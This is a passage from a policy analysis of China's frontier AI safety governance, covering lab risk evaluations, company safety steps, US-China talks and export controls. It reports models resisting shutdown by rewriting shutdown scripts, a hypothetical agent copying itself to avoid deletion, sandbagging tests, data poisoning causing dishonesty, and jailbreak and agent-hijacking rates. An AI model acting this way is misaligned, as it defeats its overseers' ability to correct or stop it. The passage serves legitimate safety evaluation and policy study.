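Self-replication is an example of how this could work. The laboratory defines it as an agent setting up a complete working copy of itself on other machines without human supervision. Suppose a company wants to give a coding agent access to rented cloud computers. The agent itself is the possible cause of harm, and the relevant capability is copying its own weights and software and starting them elsewhere.

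The company draws its yellow line at an agent making one complete copy of itself in a sealed test. Engineers tell the agent they are about to delete it, and in 3 of 20 attempts it sets up a working copy on a second machine. The agent is now in the yellow zone, so the company blocks its access to its own weights and releases it only to a few customers. The company's red line is an agent that can make copies faster than staff can find and delete them. If a later version did that, the company would have to stop. These lines and numbers are invented, but the consequences come from the framework.

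Suspending development is a stronger measure than anything in the government's AI Safety Governance Framework, but the laboratory's guide is voluntary. The guide's language of early warning predates Xi's April 2025 call. Zhou Bowen, the laboratory's director, suggested yellow and red lines at the World AI Conference in July 2024.

### The laboratory's own tests

The Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) applied the laboratory's risk thresholds to 18 models. Eight came from Alibaba and DeepSeek, and the rest from American companies and Mistral. In one test, models had to break into a server and find a hidden piece of text. Other tests checked whether models could find mistakes in biological laboratory procedures, or would underperform on purpose when given the chance.

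| Danger | Result in July 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | All models green |
| Uncontrolled AI research | All models green |
| Self-replication | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Deception | Most green, some reasoning models yellow |
| Manipulation | Most yellow |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Yellow not ruled out for most |
| Collusion | No zone assigned |

No model crossed a red line. The result for biology and chemistry is the hardest to act on, because the laboratory thought it needed a more detailed study before drawing a firmer conclusion. Thirteen of the 18 models had open weights, so their developers could no longer control deployment even if a model belonged in the yellow zone.

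The laboratory updated its tests in February 2026. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu et al., 2026) covered 13 newer models, including ones from Moonshot, ByteDance, MiniMax, Zhipu, Tencent and Alibaba. The models could quickly solve easy and moderately hard hacking tasks, but they failed at tasks that required long planning and seldom recovered from their own mistakes. Some results about loss of control were more worrying. Training data with only 1–5% bad examples could make a model dishonest in unrelated areas. Agents also developed unsafe behavior as they added to their memories and tools, and telling them to be careful gave only superficial protection.

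This update did not repeat the biology and chemistry tests, which had been the least conclusive in the first round. Neither round included the laboratory's own large models. Its evaluations would be more convincing if it published results for those models alongside its competitors' results.

### Are the models getting safer?

Concordia AI has used its Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform to try to assess what Chinese AI companies and laboratories have done about frontier risks. According to *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, the platform initially tracked models from 15 Chinese and foreign developers for cyberattack, biological, chemical and loss-of-control risks.

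Its risk index combines what a model can do with how safely it behaves. A simplified index might multiply a capability score by the share of safety tests the model fails. A model with a capability of 40 that fails 20% of the tests would score 8, and a successor with a capability of 80 that fails 40% would score 32. The index would quadruple although capability and the failure rate each only doubled, so a large rise in such an index can be less dramatic than it sounds.

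In May 2026, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that risk indices had risen severalfold and that several models had crossed a key threshold. Concordia AI launched a new version of its testing platform between the two reports, so changes in the tests may explain some of the rise.

The difference between misuse and loss of control would make sense if developers mainly worked on what regulators check. Refusing harmful requests helps a chatbot get registered, but accepting shutdown doesn't. However, the platform also covers foreign companies, which don't face the same rules, and refusals may be easier to train than acceptance of shutdown.

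Chinese companies publish few risk evaluations of their own. Concordia AI's 2025 survey found that three of 13 developers had published any. A later SemiAnalysis count, reported by China Economic Review, found no safety disclosure for 813 of 857 releases. Counting releases instead of companies penalizes a company that tests its main model thoroughly and then releases a dozen small variants.

EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) reports 57 Chinese papers on frontier safety in April 2026, up from about 36 in June 2025. Two months are weak evidence of a trend, however, and because the research groups are concentrated at universities, the papers are not good evidence of what companies do.

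### CAICT's tests of coding models

CAICT's assessment of 15 code-writing models is the most detailed test by a Chinese state body of a near-frontier risk. Nine were from Alibaba's Qwen family, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. CAICT had the models write code from a description, rewrite existing code and explain code in words. It checked whether they made errors, such as inventing functions, and whether they helped with attacks.

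AI Safety in China reported that in the first task, people without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7% of attempts. About 9.5% of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. The models refused fewer than 40% of requests that used advanced tricks to bypass their safeguards, and they resisted malicious rewriting only 53.7% of the time. Overall, CAICT rated one model's risk controllable, three low, nine medium and two high.

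These results are fairly alarming, but they had limited use as a warning. CAICT anonymised most of them, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* (2026), so a company choosing a coding model could not tell which two to avoid. All 15 models were open-source, so attackers could already download them.

In February 2026, CAICT added frontier risks to its benchmark, according to AI Safety in China. It invited companies to register for tests in June and July and offered certificates to those that took part. Testing is voluntary, so a company that expects a bad result can choose not to register. In an interview that ChinAI summarised, the legal scholar Zhang Linghan said Chinese regulation of frontier AI depends mainly on researchers' ethics and timely reports to the government, and does not require anyone to try to break a model's safeguards.

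### Z.ai delays a release

Z.ai's two-week delay in releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 is the best example of a Chinese company holding back a model because of a dangerous ability. Z.ai had deliberately trained the model to find security flaws by having it practise in controlled environments. Axios reported that the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, which was higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Z.ai gave access only to selected security partners while it strengthened the safeguards.

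Commercial interest explains the training well and may partly explain the delay, because announcing that a model is too good at hacking for immediate release is effective advertising. On the same day, Z.ai opened a website about more than 2,400 security flaws that it claimed its models had found.

Z.ai also had reason to expect regulation. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, cites a July Reuters report that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting foreign access to their best models. The options included barring public release. On 13 August, the day before Z.ai announced its delay, Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, described a system that they thought Beijing was moving towards. Under this system, developers could freely release models with basic capabilities, but models with frontier capabilities would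 need a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

Z.ai may have wanted to show that it could manage the risk before officials did so for it. But Alvin Graylin and colleagues write that heads of Chinese laboratories told him in July that the government was not pressuring them to close their models. The Trump administration was considering rules for open models too, so Z.ai had foreign regulators to consider. No public evidence shows which of these mattered most, or whether Z.ai would have waited longer if the two weeks of testing had gone badly.

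### Moonshot and ByteDance

Concordia AI reported in late October 2026 that Moonshot had taken steps to curb the use of its Kimi models in cyberattacks. Limits on Moonshot's own service are useful because many attackers lack the hardware to run a model as large as Kimi K3, but these limits don't apply to anyone who runs a downloaded copy.

Foreign customers are a plausible reason for the move. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Scientific American that Moonshot can keep selling subscriptions and access to Kimi K3 even when other companies host the model. Graylin found that a growing share of Chinese laboratories' revenue comes from abroad. By November, the Trump administration was considering disclosure requirements for American companies that use Chinese models, according to *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026). A reputation for helping hackers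 would hurt sales to those companies. The same limits would also please Chinese regulators, who had been worried about AI-assisted cyberattacks for months. Both explanations are good ones, though foreign sales are the likelier.

In August, ByteDance reportedly created a department for AI data and safety on the same level as its main business units (TechNode, *ByteDance Reportedly Forms New AI Data and Safety Department*, 2026). In October, its research unit, Seed, announced a separate department for alignment and preparedness. 杨 (2026), in *字节跳动Seed成立安全与对齐部门，聚焦智能体安全与前沿风险* ("ByteDance Seed sets up a safety and alignment department, focusing on agent safety and frontier risks"), writes that it will work on agent safety and CBRN risks. The department's head, Yan Lin, reports directly to the head of Seed.

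Chinese developers had mostly left work on frontier risks to company-wide compliance departments, and Yicai Global's *ByteDance's Seed to Form New Unit to Tackle Advanced AI Risks* (2026) describes Seed as the first Chinese frontier laboratory with its own department for these risks. Researchers inside the laboratory can influence a model's training, whereas a compliance team usually sees the model when it is nearly finished. AsiaOne's *China's ByteDance sets up AI safety team, launches global hiring drive* (2026) reports that Seed has begun recruiting 10 safety researchers worldwide. The department's reported duties include evaluation and risk monitoring, but not the power to stop a release.

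Commercial interest best explains ByteDance's work on frontier risks, because the company's own explanation is similar. Its Seed team holds internally that safety now determines whether a company can deploy its models at scale. An agent that deletes files or attacks other systems is hard to sell. This reasoning is weaker for CBRN risks, since few customers would notice whether a model knew how to make a pathogen. Regulators or Seed's own researchers may have put CBRN risks on the list.

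### DeepSeek pays for an outside test

According to Stan's *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control* (2026), Tencent had two safety firms, Alice and Fangcun AI, test its Hy4 model in November 2026, before releasing it. DeepSeek also commissioned a test that month, of a model it had already released in August. The results are in Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). DeepSeek agreed on the fee in advance and had no say over the findings.

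Concordia AI found the model much safer than the April version. The model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. It could help users find and exploit software flaws but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. It beat human baselines on some biology tests and might help people solve problems in the laboratory.

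The model had limited ability to copy or improve itself, but it rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being turned off in 40% of the relevant cases without additional guardrails and 12% with them. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) had reported similar behaviour in October. Concordia AI warns that the model often seemed to recognise the shutdown test as a test, so the percentages may not reflect its behaviour in ordinary use.

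Attacks tailored to the model lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails recovered 18 to 47 points, but people who download the weights can run the model without the guardrails.

DeepSeek's December policy requires only the ordinary safety assessment before a model's weights are released if the model is in the lowest grade, L1. DeepSeek's evaluators would presumably put this model in L1 if they agreed with Concordia AI about its capabilities. A grade that compares capabilities could miss the problem that Concordia AI found, because a model can be weaker than its rivals and still resist shutdown.

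DeepSeek has not explained why it paid for the test, which Chinese rules did not require. The assessment's title uses "systemic risk", the European Union's legal term for the dangers of the most capable models, and Concordia AI mentions that the EU's AI Office chose it for a workshop on outside evaluators. Both details suggest that the assessment was partly intended for foreign readers.

### Xi's speech or the events around it

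All these decisions came after Xi's July 2026 speech, in which he called for preventing loss of control, so the companies may have been responding to the leadership. But an OpenAI model attacked Hugging Face that same month, Chinese models were catching up with American ones at hacking, and Washington was debating what to do about open weights. Any of these could have led to much the same decisions without the speech. The reported explanations from Z.ai and ByteDance were about hackers and deploying agents, and did not rely on Xi's language about loss of control.

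The leadership's influence is easier to see in the voluntary commitments, which a state think tank promotes and a government-backed association relaunched. It is also visible in ordinary compliance. Graylin found in July that Chinese laboratories generally treated safety as following government rules and largely left loss of control out of their priorities. ByteDance's new department and DeepSeek's test suggest that this was beginning to change by the autumn, at least at those two companies.

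American chip restrictions may also have made some companies less careful. Several people told Graylin that the restrictions leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power for safety tests, and that laboratories short of resources are more likely to cut corners. This is plausible, since testing agents thoroughly takes a lot of computing power. But it is also a convenient argument for companies that want the restrictions lifted, and a company with more chips might use them all to train a stronger model.

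## How does the domestic framing shape China's dealings with other countries?

China's foreign policy also addresses the American chip restrictions that Chinese laboratories complain about. In his July 2026 speech in Shanghai, Xi asked countries to "jointly oppose overstretching the national security concept" in AI and not to place one country's security above that of others. The sentence names no country, but it fits American export controls and sanctions lists well. In the Chinese Foreign Ministry's summary, it directly follows the monitoring–warning–response formula in the same paragraph.

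Xi defines national security very broadly, yet he accuses others of stretching the concept. The two positions are compatible if security justifies a government in supervising AI on its own territory but not in withholding technology from other countries. Foreign proposals that fit this distinction, such as exchanging information about accidents, have better prospects in Beijing than proposals for foreign inspections or limits on supply.

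Cai Cuihong of Fudan University was more specific about the conditions in May 2026, according to AI Safety in China. She supported mutual exchange on incident reports, model testing methods and deepfake detection. But she wrote that China would not accept "being folded passively into" risk assessments or technology reviews that the United States defines alone. She also warned against using AI security as an all-purpose reason to restrict open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange.

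Chinese officials also use domestic phrases to defend the country's companies abroad. In October 2026 the US government ordered its civilian agencies to stop using Chinese AI products. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) reports that a Commerce Ministry spokesperson objected, saying China gives equal weight to development and security and keeps AI "safe, controllable, and reliable". Xi's phrases are unlikely to persuade an American agency, which would want test results it could check. Tencent and DeepSeek commissioned outside tests the following month, which would have been a better answer.

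### The offer to developing countries

China's offer to poorer countries is mostly about development. Xi told the Shanghai conference that China would provide 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes over five years. He also promised centres for cooperation on AI applications with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. Thirty countries will be able to use MAZU, a Chinese AI weather-warning system.

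Xi described such contributions as "international public goods". Open-source models are the best-known example, and they also benefit China. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* suggests that people who build on Chinese models may think better of China and buy more from its cloud companies. Open release also helps companies that are short of chips, since others can run the models on their own hardware. Kristy Loke, in the collection by Graylin and colleagues, sees openness as Beijing's response to American attempts to contain China. She thinks this openness also includes sharing know-how and infrastructure, so China could continue the policy even if its best models became closed.

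The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai, gives this offer a permanent institution. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, the day before Xi's speech. Foreign minister Wang Yi signed for China, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended. The reported founding members include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Brazil and Serbia, but no major Western democracy. Cheung and Wang describe WAICO's aim as closing the "intelligence gap" for developing countries, partly through an eight-point action plan from China's economic planning agency. WAICO would probably have looked quite different if its agenda had come from the CAC or the emergency ministry.

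WAICO appeared ten days after the United Nations opened its Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, the first meeting of all UN members on the subject. Analysts disagree about how the two relate. Some see WAICO as a rival, meant to set standards and make countries dependent on Chinese technology before the UN produces anything binding. Trivium China (2026) calls it a bid to compete with the United States on global AI governance. Others see it as complementing the UN. Its work on training, computing power and data closely resembles Guterres's proposed Global Fund for AI, so the two could share projects.

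Graylin thinks the first reading is right about China's intent and the second about WAICO's substance. That seems fair, since WAICO has so far produced little except a membership list and an agenda. China could both want influence and provide useful training. WAICO's first work programme will be better evidence, particularly if it includes technical standards that favour Chinese products. The organisation may also achieve very little, because China has a patchy record with technology governance organisations and has abandoned several similar platforms, according to Trivium China.

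An agenda based on development matches what many governments say they want. In the more than 1,500 submissions the UN received for its Geneva meeting, governments gave priority to building their own capacity, while most non-governmental groups ranked safety first. That focus on development makes WAICO attractive to its members, but it is a doubtful place to negotiate about frontier risks because few members train frontier models and none has made those risks its main reason for joining.

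### Talks with the United States

The United States, the country that matters most for frontier risks, is outside WAICO. American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Carnegie Endowment writes that the American side brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted relief from export controls. That November, the two countries' presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the second round of talks never took place.

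Both sides' positions had changed by the time President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?*, Julian Gewirtz, a former White House official responsible for China, said that senior Trump administration officials had at first mocked AI safety, but he thought Anthropic's Mythos model had made them take it more seriously. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment believed that Washington, not Beijing, was pushing to discuss it at the summit.

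Xi and Trump met three times in 2026, and each government gave its own account of the results. The main Chinese accounts of the September and November meetings are the Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) and Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes what the two governments published after the September visit. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke for the American side in May and in November, when he described an understanding on military AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

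| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state actors | A "constructive" exchange and an agreement to begin government talks, with no stated scope |
| Washington, September | A "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting again by November; a channel for incidents | An "AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meeting again in November; a channel for incidents. Xi also called for joint action against misuse, and for human control |
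| Shenzhen, November | Some "joint guardrails"; humans always involved in military decisions that use AI | Communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and keep AI under human control |

In May the two sides disagreed mostly about scope. Bessent's protocol would have restrained terrorists and criminals, not governments. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) reports that he also wanted to put "U.S. values" into best practices for AI and spread them worldwide. Cai had already written, in an essay published the day before the summit ended, that China would refuse rules written by Washington alone. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had spoken more generally of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off.

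The September agreement is the most solid result because both governments published nearly identical texts, which differ mainly in terminology. The White House uses "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI in general, while the Chinese text uses the term AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed on "super intelligence". CBS News also reported that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the new working groups as a way to stop disputes from escalating.

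By contrast, the understanding on military AI comes from Bessent's account. It would extend the 2024 agreement beyond nuclear weapons, and it is consistent with what Xi has said about human control. But the Chinese account of the Shenzhen meeting doesn't mention military decisions, so other governments have no Chinese text to cite if Beijing later interprets the understanding differently. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, called the understanding the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation between two technological superpowers. Michelle Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, found that the leaders were friendly but that the disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved.

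Xi used one domestic phrase in these meetings. In July he told the Shanghai conference that AI must always be under human control, and he said nearly the same to Trump in September and November. But the passages on AI in both official accounts leave out the rest of his Shanghai sentence, which covered monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xi raised the aim with the United States but treated the systems for achieving it as a domestic matter.

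The incident channel is the closest thing to an international version of those systems. Chinese organisations already have a similar duty to report emergencies, which may be one reason Beijing accepted the channel. Neither government has publicly defined an incident, and TC260's damage-based grades would be a poor guide. If an agent from a Chinese laboratory copied itself onto a server in Singapore and engineers deleted the copy before it did any harm, the laboratory might give the incident the lowest grade, but American officials would probably want to hear about it immediately.

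Graylin writes that participants in a session at the Shanghai conference proposed getting around such problems with a shared list of incident types, a common reporting form, and thresholds for deciding which incidents are urgent. Each country could keep its own laws. The participants' precedent was the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, under which the American and Soviet navies followed common procedures to avoid collisions while remaining adversaries.

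### The call to slow down

In mid-September 2026, leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers proposed slowing AI development and made new commitments of their own. Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed both. The proposal is a good test of how much the domestic framing matters, because it coincided with an unusually frank Chinese statement of the danger. Version 3.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework, published on 14 September, warned about self-accelerating AI.

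Beijing nevertheless rejected the American calls, Rao reported that month. Officials can consistently accept the Framework's account of the risks and refuse this remedy, because the Framework's own remedies, such as tests and standards, let development continue. TC260 must have drafted most of version 3.0 before the American proposal appeared, so the document cannot have been a reply to it.

Distrust was the other obstacle. Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* mentions an earlier opinion article in Chinese state media that accused the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. Anthropic was also poorly placed to make the case for a slowdown. On 14 May, during the Beijing summit, it had published a report on American and Chinese leadership in AI. The company argued that advanced chips remain essential for training frontier models, and warned that Chinese laboratories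 were using loopholes in export controls to catch up. Fudan University's analysts read the report as a call for Washington to slow China's AI development. Four months later, Chinese officials could easily suspect that a general slowdown had the same purpose.

Whether a slowdown would disadvantage China depends on its design. Suppose the best American model is six months ahead of the best Chinese one. If all developers stopped work for a year, the Americans would still be six months ahead afterward. But if an agreement limited only how capable models could become, Chinese developers could continue until they reached the limit, and the lead would disappear. Such a limit might therefore appeal to Beijing if China could check whether American companies were secretly training stronger models, but it would appeal less to Washington.

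Some Chinese statements since September leave room for a narrower agreement. Thorbecke quotes Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, as saying that AI systems that improve themselves will require international cooperation on safety. Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission said that no single company, industry or country could handle AI safety alone. Neither endorsed slowing down, but their remarks are compatible with a rule that developers must pass agreed tests before letting a model improve itself without supervision. Ambassador Xie's comparison with checking the brakes also fits such a rule, because it implies that development would continue.

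### Which topics are workable?

Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for US–China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, looked for common ground in more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the two countries, read in the original languages. They found strong or moderate overlap on the transparency of algorithms and the reliability of AI systems, among other subjects. China's 2023 rules on generative AI already require companies to work on both, so Chinese officials could discuss them without going beyond existing policy. The method is useful for finding a first agenda but less useful for predicting what either government will accept, since a country can share a concern and still refuse an agreement about it. The documents also predate Xi's 2026 remarks on loss of control.

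Graylin's August 2026 field report for the Asia Society is based on conversations instead of documents. It ranks joint action against malicious users ahead of proposals about loss of control. His Chinese contacts were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. Their most frequent request was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists, which they saw as an easy way to show good faith.

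Graylin's ranking of the topics is open to doubt. Sheehan thinks Chinese officials worry less than Americans about foreign terrorists. In his view, they see terrorism mainly as a domestic problem, and abroad they mostly fear the United States. That would mean joint work against terrorists has weaker support in Beijing than Graylin expected. Gewirtz disagreed. He described Xi's leadership as more preoccupied with worst cases than any other government he could think of, and attributed its limited interest in AI-enabled chemical and biological weapons to assumptions about the technology that may be changing. If he is right, better evidence about what models can do could quickly increase support for joint work.

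Chinese experts had also raised loss of control before the May summit. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University proposed joint assessment of risks such as loss of control over AI agents, terrorist misuse and deepfakes. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a prominent foreign policy think tank, warned that loss of control could cause nuclear, biological and financial security problems. It argued that only China and the United States had the resources to lead the world towards a solution. These experts don't decide policy, but Chinese negotiators would consult people like them.

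Xi's Shanghai speech and the meetings that followed also count against Graylin's ranking. Triolo recounts that a leading AI safety researcher at the conference joked that Xi's comments on safety "could have been written by me". The Chinese account of the September meeting gave one sentence each to misuse and human control, while the November account mentioned human control but not misuse. Bessent's original idea of keeping models from non-state actors has not led to any published agreement.

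However, "human control" is much vaguer than "loss of control". It covers both a general who delegates a decision to a machine and a model that disables its own shutdown script. A government can also endorse it without testing anything. Graylin could still be right about detailed proposals. Neither country has announced a joint measure specifically on runaway AI, and China's most concrete step on AI abroad since the summer, its draft export controls, is aimed partly at misuse.

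The safest starting point for a proposal is therefore the wording that Xi has already used with Trump. A shared method for testing whether models accept shutdown could be presented as a way to keep AI under human control. Several of Graylin's Chinese contacts volunteered support for an international standard on safety evaluation, similar to those of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Such a standard could include tests of both shutdown and weapons-related abilities. Sheehan also favours technical talks about testing, because Chinese companies have done much less of it than American ones. But he warns that a method for detecting a dangerous ability can help a developer create it. The two sides would therefore have to share only fairly general information, at least about weapons.

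### Export controls and open weights

On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of controlled exports, 23 of them in AI and the rest in biotechnology and solar power. Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that China would prohibit exports of 14 of these technologies and restrict exports of the other 26. The Commerce Ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country. Public consultation closed on 15 November.

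According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the ministry said that most AI technologies would remain freely exportable under the controls. The controls mainly distinguish between using a Chinese model over the internet and moving the technology itself abroad.

| Activity | Treatment in the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreigners use a Chinese model through a website, an app or a programming interface | Not covered |
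| A Chinese company installs a model containing restricted technology on servers abroad | Covered, with simpler licensing if it runs its own computing centre there |
| A developer exports open-source technology that falls under the controls | Covered, with simpler licensing |
| Foreigners use technology that is already public through open-source releases or academic papers | Not covered |

Exporters had to start registering certain transfers immediately, before the rules were final. *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026) reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing within a week, according to a social media account affiliated with state television. The quick approvals support Concordia AI's conclusion that the controls were "not the end of open weight" models. They also fit Xi's speech encouraging open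 source three months earlier, since a ban would have embarrassed him in front of WAICO's members.

The state now has a point at which it could check an open-weight model before release, which is the important change for frontier safety. Once a model is released, the controls would be useless, as Z.ai's GLM-5.3 illustrates. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reports that the draft controls would prohibit exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict technology for discovering security flaws. GLM-5.3 is very good at finding such flaws, and its weights were already available for download.

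The draft could cover a successor to GLM-5.3, but it's unclear whether officials would ask for tests of how well the model attacks networks or only check whether it reveals valuable Chinese engineering. In July, contributors to DigiChina's forum on Xi's speech wondered whether talk of export controls came from concern about AI safety or from fear of losing know-how. Both motives seem to be behind the draft, though the safety concern seems to be mostly about misuse. The ministry cited AI that can write and modify malicious software by itself and threaten critical infrastructure. But concern about cyberattacks doesn't explain controls on solar technology, and none of the publicly stated reasons is about a model escaping its developer's control.

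The controls also weaken Xi's complaint about overstretching national security. American officials can now point out that Beijing withholds AI technology on security grounds too. China could reply that its list is narrow and that ordinary users abroad keep their access. This reply would be convincing as long as licences are easy to get. If Chinese officials began refusing licences for the best models, a hospital in Jakarta could still use a Chinese chatbot online, but it could no longer download the newest model and keep its patients' data on its own computers. It would then depend on a Chinese company's servers and get much less than the open technology Xi offered to developing countries in July.

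## Does the official language show concern about catastrophe or about political control?

Official statements about AI safety raise the same doubts about motive as the export controls. When Xi says that AI must stay under human control, he may fear a catastrophe, want the Party to control AI output, or want China to look responsible abroad. Agencies below him may use the same words for different purposes. These explanations can all be partly true, but they lead to different predictions about what China will do next.

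### Concern about catastrophe

In *China Is Taking AI Safety Seriously. So Must the U.S.* (August 2025), Concordia AI founder Brian Tse challenged the American belief that Beijing doesn't care about AI safety. He cited Xi's April warning of "unprecedented" risks, the national emergency plan and compulsory pre-launch assessments. He added that regulators had recently removed more than 3,500 non-compliant AI products from the market, and that China had issued more national AI standards in six months than in the previous three years.

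Most of this evidence shows that China regulates AI, but not that it fears a catastrophe. The compulsory assessments mainly cover content, and a product can break Chinese rules without being dangerous.

Stronger evidence of concern about catastrophe comes from after Tse's article. In November 2025 the government's white paper on arms control said that risks from combining AI with dual-use chemicals were increasingly prominent. According to AI Safety in China, this appears to be the first central government policy document to highlight that danger. In the same month, an expert committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, warned of risks to "even human survival". It proposed international emergency protocols under which countries would suspend risky experiments and stop deploying dangerous models. The latest AI Safety Governance Framework and Xi's 2026 remarks on loss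 of control followed.

However, the official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and didn't discuss its safety. The white paper's sections on biological, nuclear and cyber issues didn't mention dangers from AI either. In late 2025, experts close to the government were more worried than its leaders were willing to say in public.

Elmgren, Singer and Guest reached a similarly mixed conclusion that October in AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* They were encouraged that the Shanghai AI Laboratory was studying much the same risks as British and American evaluators, partly with the British AI Security Institute's software. But they found that CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutions, had no dedicated staff or budget and no website in Chinese. Many observers had expected the Party's 2024 call for AI oversight to produce an institute that would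 test frontier models, but CnAISDA was mainly a platform for talking to foreigners. Elmgren, Singer and Guest concluded that frontier safety ranked below development, and wrote that a larger domestic role for CnAISDA would be stronger evidence of concern.

### Political control

The China Media Project argued in July 2025 that Western researchers were too quick to believe that Chinese and Western ideas of safety were converging. Its best evidence is a set of sample questions for testing chatbots, which one of the main bodies behind the 2025 content standard helped write. The questions treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as possible "terrorism and extremism".

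Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December 2024 safety pledge also contributed to that standard, so they probably understood *anquan* in much the same way in both documents.

The China Media Project also asked three Chinese models to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek recommended none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's model suggested some but also recommended government-sponsored initiatives. Zhipu regularly sends people to international meetings on AI safety, but its model denied that Taiwan had ever had a "democratization process".

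On 28 November 2025 the Politburo held a study session on governing the internet, at which Xi called for unified Party leadership and told online platforms to spread "positive energy". In its introduction to the translation *At the 23rd Collective Study Session of the Chinese Communist Party*, CSET judges that Xi sees AI more as a help to the Party in controlling the internet than as a threat to that control. The session is good evidence that information control remains a high priority, but it is little evidence of what Xi means by AI safety, because its subject was the internet.

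The models' behavior offers some support for this reading. CNAS (2026) assessed systems from seven leading Chinese developers and found that each new model was more ideologically aligned with the Party. It also found that agents based on DeepSeek's models were 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. Companies that improve political compliance while leaving agents easy to hijack are probably responding to what regulators check. A shortage of computing power for safety work could also explain part of the difference.

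Political control explains the older rules better than the newer language. To censor chatbots, the CAC doesn't need to warn about models that disable shutdown scripts, since it already has that power. According to Catherine Thorbecke's column in Jewish World Review, Concordia AI's 2026 annual report found that concern had shifted from what AI systems can say to what they can do as agents became more common.

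Beijing's tolerance of open-weight models may be only weak further evidence against this reading, because officials could care a great deal about dissent and still allow them. Users can retrain a downloaded model to discuss forbidden subjects, but Graham Webster, writing in Tech Policy Press, thinks officials are confident, probably with good reason, that they already control the domestic internet. Anyone who used a model to organise opposition would still have to reach people through platforms that check identities and monitor posts. The most capable models can also need millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

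A desire for political control can also lead to real concern about runaway AI. Sheehan and Singer point out that a system beyond human control would also be beyond the Party's control. A leadership that tries to keep every powerful organisation under its authority has an obvious reason to fear such a system, even if it has never thought much about human extinction.

### National standing

In DigiChina's forum on Xi's July 2026 speech, Xiaomeng Lu offers a third explanation. She argues that as Chinese models approach the frontier, China can lead credibly only if it addresses other countries' concerns. In 2025, more than 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state called for binding international limits on AI. Chinese leaders have an incentive to show such people that they share these worries, especially in countries where Chinese and American companies compete for customers. Lu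 leaves open whether the change was strategic or opportunistic.

Chinese experts also resent the prestige that American companies gain from safety. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a researcher at Tsinghua University, criticises the praise for Anthropic's decision to limit access to its Mythos model at first. Dong writes that judgments of such a model's danger rely mostly on standards that American institutions wrote for American products, and calls the restricted release a claim to the moral high ground. Anyone who holds this view has a reason to want Chinese standards and warnings, regardless of the actual danger.

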